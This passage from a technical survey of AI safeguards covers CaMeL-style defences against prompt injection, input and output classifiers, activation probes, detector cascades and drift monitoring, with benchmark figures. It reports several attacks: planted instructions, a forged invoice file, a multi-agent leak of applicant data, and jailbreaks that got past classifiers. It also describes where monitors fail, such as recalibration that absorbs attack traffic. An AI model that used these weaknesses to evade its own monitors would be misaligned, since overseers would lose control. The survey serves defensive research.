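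The second rule also stops an honest customer who has lost access to an old mailbox and asks for a reply at a new address, so a staff member has to confirm the request. If there are many such requests, staff may start approving them without checking, a danger noted in the DeepMind paper.

A simpler policy would drop the first rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a scheme that always permits calls without consequences and checks only the others. The second rule would still keep one customer's data from reaching another. Checking reads as well gives some protection if a label is wrong, as would a credential that opens only the record for ticket 512.

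The policy does not check whether the reply is true. Hidden text could lead the quarantined model to promise a refund, and the policy would still allow the email because it goes to the right person and contains only that person's data. The labels can also be misleading. If customers can edit the address in their own record, someone who has taken over an account controls a value that the policy trusts.

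Some requirements don't fit this method. For example, the shop may want every ticket to end in a reply or a handover to a person, but no single call breaks that rule. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) turn the program into a formal model of its possible paths and check rules about order and completion before anything runs. In a security-operations scenario, their checker rejected all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. They chose the seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows a difference in scope more than in quality.

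### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless office, chat, banking and travel tasks in which researchers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm that it eliminates nearly all attacks but cast doubt on whether task performance is comparable.

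*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two models, with and without CaMeL's policies. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) introduced a successor to CaMeL that also plans first and then checks the flow of data, and tested it on all 97 tasks with a small GPT-5.4 model.

| System and model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
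|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | On | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | Off | 53% | 4 of 949 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | On | 29% | 0 of 949 |

Even without the policies, writing the program before reading any untrusted data stopped almost every attack. The policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The banking figures have wide margins of error because they come from three attempts at each of 16 tasks, and some attacked runs never finished. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern from rerunning CaMeL on the full benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

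The table probably understates how much the policies help. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack need a tool call that a program for the harmless task would never contain. An attacker who knew the design would instead try to corrupt an address or an amount, which the policies check. AgentDojo's attacks have also become weak against the newest models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of the benchmark without CaMeL, but they caution that this does not show immunity to stronger attacks.

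### Where the usefulness goes

Part of the loss occurs because the policies work as intended. In the SPA test, the flow check rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the program passed something from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, as it must when a user asks it to pay the bill in a file. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose programs can explicitly mark such a value as trusted. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking sources can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to follow the file.

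Other tasks fail because the model writes a poor program. It must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so researchers have to add exact descriptions of what each tool returns. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Another 22 failed in both CaMeL and their extension of it because the program did not do what the user wanted. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attacked runs of CaMeL with the MiniMax-M2.7 model in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. An agent that does almost nothing also resists attacks, so a low rate of successful attacks means little without the task completion rate.

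Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, and found an average performance drop of 21.6 percentage points across five models but only 13.4 for the two strongest. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task as an agent with no defence.

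### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's central guarantee is that untrusted data can't add steps to the program. That data can still determine which existing branch runs, so the protection depends on what the program contains. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the attacker's text only had to trigger the right branch.

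The guarantee also holds only if the user's request is honest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of the system's main gaps. In the February exercise, the privileged model would have received the harmful step as part of the user's instructions. A policy that checked only where data came from would have accepted the outside address, since the user supplied it. A rule barring outsiders from reading the credentials file could still have stopped the transfer.

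Labels only protect against the data flows that the interpreter tracks. Garby and colleagues identified cases where CaMeL fails to track a secret, for instance when a program reveals something by skipping a step, and they wrote a language whose tracking rules come with a machine-checked proof. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that data also influences ordinary agents when a model rewords it, bases a decision on it or stores it in memory for a later session. Their tracker looks for these routes offline, so it can help explain an incident but can't block one. SPA handles memory by storing each result with its labels and showing the planning model only a description of the result. For example, an account number from a forged invoice processed on Monday is still labeled untrusted when the user asks for payment on Tuesday.

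Several agents working together can break the guarantee even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator inserted a summary of the database into its instruction to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as trusted, including text an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.2% to zero. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.2 percentage points, in addition to the drop caused by CaMeL itself.

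## Filtering prompts and outputs as they are generated

Limits on files, networks and tools cannot stop harm from the answer itself, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training. The large providers therefore also run classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs.

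### From the prompt to a stop

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from two classifiers, both language models retrained for the job. Suppose a user asks how a certain pesticide affects the nervous system. The input classifier scores the prompt before the model writes anything, and the user gets a refusal if the score is above a set threshold. This is an ordinary toxicology question, so it passes and the model begins its answer.

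The output classifier then rescores the answer after every new token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. A paragraph on how the chemical acts on nerves scores low. If the answer moves on to producing a related weapon, the score rises, and the system stops generating when the score crosses the threshold.

Each training example has one label for the whole answer, but the classifier has to judge answers that have barely begun. Training therefore compares the prediction at every token with the final label. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they used the highest score so far as the prediction:

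p(*t*) = max(s(1), s(2), …, s(*t*))

Here s(*t*) is the score after token *t*. The maximum can never fall, which matches deployment, where a stopped answer does not resume.

The constitution in the name is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training uses the list to write thousands of example prompts and answers. Anthropic can therefore cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

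### Showing text at once or holding it back

A provider can show each token as soon as the model generates it, or hold some back while the classifier checks more of the output. Holding back 50 tokens from a model that generates 100 tokens a second adds half a second before the first word appears. After that, the text arrives at its usual speed. Holding back a complete answer of 1,000 tokens would keep the user waiting ten seconds.

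A buffer helps only if the classifier recognises the harm in time. If the classifier needs 80 tokens of harmful text to cross the threshold, a 50-token buffer still lets the user see the first 30. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, measured such delays on step-by-step solutions to maths problems, where the monitor had to catch wrong answers. By the time it caught one, it had read about half of the solution on average. Harmful text may well be easier to recognise early than mathematical errors, but in a long answer a delay of that size would exceed any buffer users would tolerate.

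A system can also fail to stop a response after flagging it. In Anthropic's tests, a fault in the surrounding software released up to 128 tokens, about a paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged the text, which made it seem that one participant had beaten the classifiers.

### Guard models

Anthropic's two classifiers are guard models, separate language models that label text as safe or unsafe. A guard model needs only the text, so a company can add one to a model it rents from someone else. But the guard model has to process all the text it checks, which costs money and adds delay.

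Some guard models come with fixed categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that accepts text and images and returns an overall flag and a score for each category. Other guard models apply a policy that the customer writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reasons about whether a text breaks the policy. On an OpenAI moderation test set, both sizes of the model had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate) of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for the larger general model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that the reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power. The model is therefore a poor choice for rescoring an answer after every token.

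A guard model can work as its developers intended and still miss what a customer forbids. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested three guard models against a policy that counted a promise to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer contained nothing harmful yet. On one of the two test sets, the two models that had learned to judge only content caught these promises about 12 percentage points less often than the violations they had been trained on.

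Sandoval and Topcu then trained a small add-on to estimate when a guard model's verdict would conflict with the customer's policy and reverse those verdicts. Across the three models and two test sets, the add-on caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the guard models had missed. The share of safe items blocked fell in some cases and rose in others, by up to 7 percentage points. The correct answers came from another language model applying the written policy, so the gains partly reflect agreement with that model.

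Most guard models also learn from finished text, which makes it harder for them to judge a partial answer. When Schirmer and colleagues fed growing conversations to Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, its catch rate levelled off below 80%. A much smaller classifier, trained to judge unfinished text, caught nearly everything on a different test set, but its training examples came from the same collection as that test set, so the comparison favours it.

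### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They argue that a novice trying to build a weapon needs correct help at many steps and can't tell good advice from bad, so an attack that works only now and then is of limited use.

Anthropic ran a bug-bounty programme that offered outside testers up to $15,000 to break a prototype by getting it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

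A later version used less computing power and refused less often. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

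A success rate of 4.4% understates the risk because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 different attacks would have about a 90% chance that at least one worked. A public contest in February 2025 was a more realistic test. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader immediately told contestants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Both conditions helped the contestants, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

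### Reading prompt and answer together

In the 2025 design, the input classifier had access only to the prompt and the output classifier only to the answer. This was a structural weakness because some answers look harmless without the prompt that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, a guard model that processes the prompt first and then continuously scores the answer in the context of that prompt.

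Paid testers searched both designs for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in about 226,000 on the new one, the exchange classifier. However, it cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

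### Activation probes

For every token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers directly. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z(*t*) = **w** · **a**(*t*) + b

Here **a**(*t*) holds the activations at token *t*, while **w** and b are learned in training. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

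Only the company that runs the model can read its activations, so customers who use it through an API cannot add a probe. A probe also works on only one model, because the same activation values represent something different in another model.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd word can't condemn a whole answer. They also give each token a weight in the training loss:

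weight(*t*) = exp(z̄(*t*)) / Σ exp(z̄(*k*))

Here z̄ is the averaged score, and the sum runs over all scored tokens in the exchange. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get very little weight. Without this weighting, training would penalise the probe for not flagging the harmless opening of an answer that later turns harmful.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with testers whose attacks weren't used in training. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks through when every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats. It beat a small guard model and nearly matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based model worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Because the exchanges were recorded before the test, the results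 don't show how well the probe works against attackers who adapt to it.

| Detector | What it reads | Added cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | Prompt or answer, as text | A second model's work on all the text | Text that looks harmless alone, and anything outside the policy it learned |
| Exchange classifier | Prompt and growing answer together | Half as much again as Anthropic's older pair | Harm that depends on facts outside the conversation |
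| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers | Close to zero | Inputs unlike its training data, such as very long prompts |

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks everything and passes doubtful cases to a costly one. If the cheap detector costs *c*₁ per exchange, the costly one *c*₂, and a share *e* of the traffic goes on to the second stage, then:

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

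The first stage of Anthropic's original cascade used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. Most of that 43% came from the first stage. Replacing that stage with a probe brings *c*₁ close to zero, and Anthropic's probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 5.5%. This agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report between the two systems.

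False alarms are acceptable in the first stage, which uses less compute, because they trigger a second check instead of a refusal. But the second stage never checks harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

In Anthropic's final system, the second stage combines its own score with the probe's, in nearly equal parts. The table compares the four systems.

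| System | Cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer system clearly costs much less to run, but whether it is more robust is less certain. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the forbidden questions and the rewards between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

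Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. They measured the 0.05% over a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it. The figure includes any requests that really were harmful, so it slightly overstates the rate of false alarms.

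Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody in the bounty programme had found such an attack on the cascade of two guard models either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Getting past the filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49% respectively, though a better attack might lower it less.

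### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has used probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several probe designs on prompts alone and compared them with Gemini models instructed to act as guards. The table shows error rates for two of those models, the probe the researchers selected, and a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt.

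| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Very long attacks missed | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks reworded by a model missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

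The averaging probe fails on long prompts because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the score from one harmful request. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Taking the highest score without averaging can cause false alarms, and one such design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much.

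Kramár and colleagues claim in one place that their probes outperform the language models, but in their main results the selected probe had a higher combined error rate (2.64%) than Flash (2.04%). Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which is fairer and still impressive for a detector that costs over 10,000 times less. The combined error rate weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when a detector misses many attacks.

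Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. It passes prompts with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends the rest to Flash to decide. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers acknowledge that none of these methods does much against attackers who adapt.

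### OpenAI's biology monitor

In OpenAI's cascade for biological weapons, a fast classifier decides whether content concerns biology, and a model that uses more compute examines only the content that does. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Recognising biology is easier, and it probably leaves an attacker fewer ways to slip past the first stage. However, harmless biology questions, such as a student's question about cell division, also go to the second stage, so the compute required depends on how much biology people ask about.

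OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra at the High level of biological and chemical capability, at which the company requires such safeguards. OpenAI ran the model's jailbreak tests with the production classifiers switched off, so the results measure how well the model itself refuses rather than how much the monitor catches. OpenAI has also adapted the biology policy for images, in case someone asks for dangerous instructions as a diagram. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the image monitor's catch rate and precision as comparable to those of the company's text monitors, but gives no number for either.

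### Images

Many image models start from random noise and refine the whole picture in repeated steps. A classifier can recognise little in the picture for much of that process, so the useful checks come before and after it. For Images 2.5, a language model first checks the written request. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules, checks the prompt together with any picture the user has uploaded, because a harmless photo and a harmless-sounding edit can together produce a sexual image of a real person. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Users already wait for an image to finish, so this last check inconveniences them far less than holding back a whole text answer would.

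OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table gives results for the larger set of categories on GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in the release. The last column is the number of blocked requests divided by the sum of blocked requests and unsafe images shown.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Implied catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
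| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

Wrongdoing stands out because more than a fifth of the prompts that did not lead to safe pictures ended with an unsafe image being shown. Its overall share of unsafe images shown looks small only because most of its prompts led to safe pictures. The implied catch rates are somewhat generous, since some blocked requests might have produced a harmless picture. Extremism had no unsafe images, but the percentages fit a set of just 39 prompts, so the true rate could still be several per cent. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, lists a successor, Images 2.6.

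To find out which check catches the bad images, a developer has to let every image finish and run each check separately. OpenAI defined such measures for Images 2.0, including the share of bad images that only the prompt check caught. If that share is close to zero, the prompt check mainly avoids generating images that the final check would block anyway.

Outside testers have got past both checks. Malwarebytes reported that Mindgard, an AI security company, obtained images of extreme violence from ChatGPT in 2026. Mindgard told OpenAI in May and had apparently received no reply when it published its findings on 22 June. OpenAI later told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards. The case shows that the checks can fail, but not how often they do.

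Sexual images of children need different tools, because most developers cannot legally hold examples to train on. OpenAI compares uploads with hashes, short fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, and uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for new images. Hash matching produces few false matches but can't detect an image that nobody has catalogued. Some developers avoid handling real abuse images by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator, but according to Tech Policy Press, classifiers trained on real abuse images detect a broader range of abuse.

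OpenAI attaches a signed record of origin to images that pass every check. It also embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks don't block anything, but they can help people identify an image as generated after it has spread.

### Audio and video

When an assistant writes its reply as text and then reads it aloud, the provider can filter the text first. People speak at about three or four tokens a second, so if the model writes 100 tokens a second, the classifier can check text well before the listener hears it. Models that produce sound directly lose much of this advantage. The provider can transcribe the sound and filter the transcript, but transcription takes time and leaves out tone of voice. A transcript also can't show whether the voice imitates a real person. The provider can detect imitation by comparing the sound with that person's voice, or prevent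 it by limiting the model to approved voices.

For video, a provider can check the prompt and any uploaded picture as it would for a still image, but checking the finished clip takes more work. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 frames, and a classifier that samples one frame a second checks only ten of them, so it can miss something that appears briefly. Some harm also comes from the movement or from the combination of picture and sound, so a clip can be forbidden even if every frame passes on its own. A complete check has to cover the frames, the soundtrack and the two together, and a live video call leaves hardly any time for it.

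### The same words for different purposes

A security consultant testing a client's website and a criminal attacking it may type the same request. Even a better filter cannot tell them apart from the text, because they differ in who is asking and whether the site's owner has agreed. Biology has the same problem, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme share many methods.

In Google's tests, harmless questions from people doing legitimate security work, such as how a well-known breach happened or whether a piece of code is vulnerable, set off false alarms about 10 to 47 times as often as ordinary coding prompts did, depending on the detector. Google accepts this to some extent. When it sets a threshold, it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless question that resembles an attack.

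Anthropic responds by describing permitted content as carefully as forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues consider this essential for avoiding needless refusals, because the classifier then learns from pairs of similar cases, such as recipes for mustard and for mustard gas. This works when the texts differ, but not when the consultant and the criminal send the same text.

OpenAI also varies Astra's restrictions by user. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. Before the launch, it announced that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features would go first to a group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones, but this may be true of clear cases and still leave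 ambiguous ones unresolved. Separate access lets the provider apply a looser filter to approved users and a stricter one to everybody else. However, the provider has to verify who the approved users are, and an independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them may find verification harder than a large company does.

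## Thresholds, false alarms and changing traffic

A provider that wants a stricter filter for some users can run the same classifier for everyone and change only the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless material. How much of that a company can tolerate depends largely on how rare the harm is. If *r* is the catch rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then:

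precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and checks a million actions. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor catches nine of the ten harmful actions and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is 0.18%. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it catches 900 and raises almost the same number of false alarms, so its precision is about 15%. On a test set in which half the actions are harmful, its precision would be 99.4%. Precision on such a test set is therefore almost useless to a customer for predicting what share of alarms will be real in use.

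If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million actions, for half the flags to be real. Anthropic's cheapest text filter refuses about 0.05% of real traffic, more than 50 times that rate. A company can instead use a cascade, in which a second stage checks the actions flagged by the first. The table assumes the second stage keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

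| Base rate and stages | Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, one stage | 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 1 in 100,000, two stages | 10 | 8.1 | 250 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000, one stage | 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000, two stages | 1,000 | 810 | 250 | 76% |

If a person spends two minutes on each flag, the second stage cuts review time at the lower base rate from 167 hours to under nine. But it also lowers the catch rate from 90% to 81%, so the number of missed actions nearly doubles. Even after both stages, only about one flag in 32 is real at the lower base rate. That is far too few to justify suspending accounts automatically, but a human reviewer could probably handle the false alarms.

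The 5% may be optimistic. The only harmless actions that reach the second stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged, and the second may well flag them too. A company should therefore measure the second stage on items the first stage flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

### Setting a threshold by risk control

Risk control is a family of statistical methods for choosing a threshold so that one kind of error stays below a stated limit. Schirmer and colleagues applied it to text that a model is still writing. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ. Because the estimate has many chances to fall below λ during a long answer, they count a false alarm if it does so at any step of a safe output.

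To choose λ, a company needs outputs that someone has already labelled. Suppose that *n* of them are safe and that *k* of those would set off an alarm at a given λ. The company picks the highest λ for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the limit on false alarms. With 999 safe outputs and a limit of 1%, up to nine may set off an alarm. The added ones keep a small sample from promising too much. To guarantee the 0.0009% mentioned above, a company would need more than 111,000 safe examples without a single false alarm among them.

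This rule keeps the false-alarm rate under the limit on average, over all the labelled sets the company might have drawn. But the company has only one set, and an unlucky draw can produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds the limit. A stricter version of the rule keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For the same 999 outputs, the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use would then permit three false alarms instead of nine. This requires a lower threshold, so the monitor catches less.

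The same method can limit misses instead, but the company then needs at least 99 harmful examples for a limit of 1%. It may not have that many when a new kind of attack appears. Schirmer and colleagues found that tight limits on misses led to many false alarms.

In the paper's tests on maths solutions and harmful conversations, the single threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the limits. E-valuators, a more complex method that accumulates evidence from step to step, sometimes caught more bad outputs than the single threshold but took longer to do so, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit at two settings.

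A guaranteed limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches much harm, because that depends on the verifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the writing model's own confidence in its words, the share of wrong maths solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm limit of 30%. The lowest limit in that comparison was 5%, a hundred times the refusal rate of Anthropic's filter, so the results don't show how well the method works at the rates a large provider needs.

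All these guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the labelled data. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set several detectors to block 1% of a collection of general instructions and found that the block rate was different on other harmless text.

### Noticing that traffic has changed

Labels for live traffic are slow and expensive to collect, so several groups have looked for signs of change that need none. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored only the scores that a safety classifier produces. The method stores a reference set of scores from ordinary traffic and compares it with the latest 100 or 200. For every possible score *x*, it works out what share of each set lies at or below *x*, and takes the largest gap:

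D = max |F_recent(*x*) − F_reference(*x*)|

If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level that harmless traffic rarely reaches.

Leong tested this on four classifiers with streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as reworded harmful requests or jailbreaks from public databases. All 800 runs ended in an alarm, but in 106 of them an alarm went off before the change or in a matching stream with no change. Counting those runs as failures gives a detection rate of 86.8%. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

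This was an easy test because the traffic went from harmless to mostly harmful all at once. In a simulation where attacks made up a steady 12% of traffic, the same monitor detected only 55% of them and needed about 1,400 prompts. A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, detected attacks at that rate after 88 prompts and at a 4% rate after about 930. But on mixed harmless traffic, the cumulative-sum monitor's false-alarm rate was about 7% in one run and 100% in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

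Harmless changes in traffic also set off alarms. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and long conversations, the original monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%. The mixture excluded every prompt that the classifier itself scored as harmful, including 62% of the creative writing, so the classifier's own false alarms may well be a bigger problem on such traffic than the monitor's.

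A monitor that uses only classifier scores can also miss harmful text that the classifier mistakes for safe, because that text gets scores like those of ordinary traffic. Leong's monitor failed to detect a small set of such attacks in 38 of 40 runs.

Sandoval and Topcu tried to get around this with their add-on for guard models, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its scores. Their monitor counts the verdicts that the add-on rates as probably wrong and raises an alarm if the count stays high. They tested it by gradually mixing a new category of harm into ordinary traffic, from nothing to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected all ten categories in every run, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the mixing began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of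 90 runs on unchanged traffic. A monitor that used only scores, much like Leong's, also detected the new category in every run, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, but raised no false alarms.

### How many labels a check needs

An alarm shows that traffic has changed, but somebody has to label a sample to find out whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. In Sandoval and Topcu's system, an alarm triggers an audit of 300 labelled items, which the system uses to retrain the add-on. It then tests the retrained add-on on another 300 and accepts the update if the catch rate and the share of harmless items blocked are each within five percentage points of their earlier levels. If the update fails, the system enlarges the audit.

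This restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 episodes, using a median of 600 labels and never more than 1,500. The update improved the catch rate in only 44 of those 79. In many of the others, the old version was probably still good enough, and the labels confirmed this. Using all available labels restored the standard in only 87 episodes. The labels again came from a language model, and the researchers simulated the changes, so human labelling of real traffic could give different results.

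Repeated recalibration can make a monitor miss attacks, because each recalibration sets the current mix of traffic as normal. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row, two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, because the monitor's reference already contained so much attack material. Recalibration helped with Leong's creative writing, but a company that recalibrates without checking what is new in its traffic can end up with a monitor that treats an attack as normal.

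A company can also label a few items continuously. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine one labelled item per step with 15 unlabelled ones. A second model judges all of them, and the labelled items show how far its judgements are off:

estimated error = judged error on unlabelled items + (true error − judged error on labelled items)

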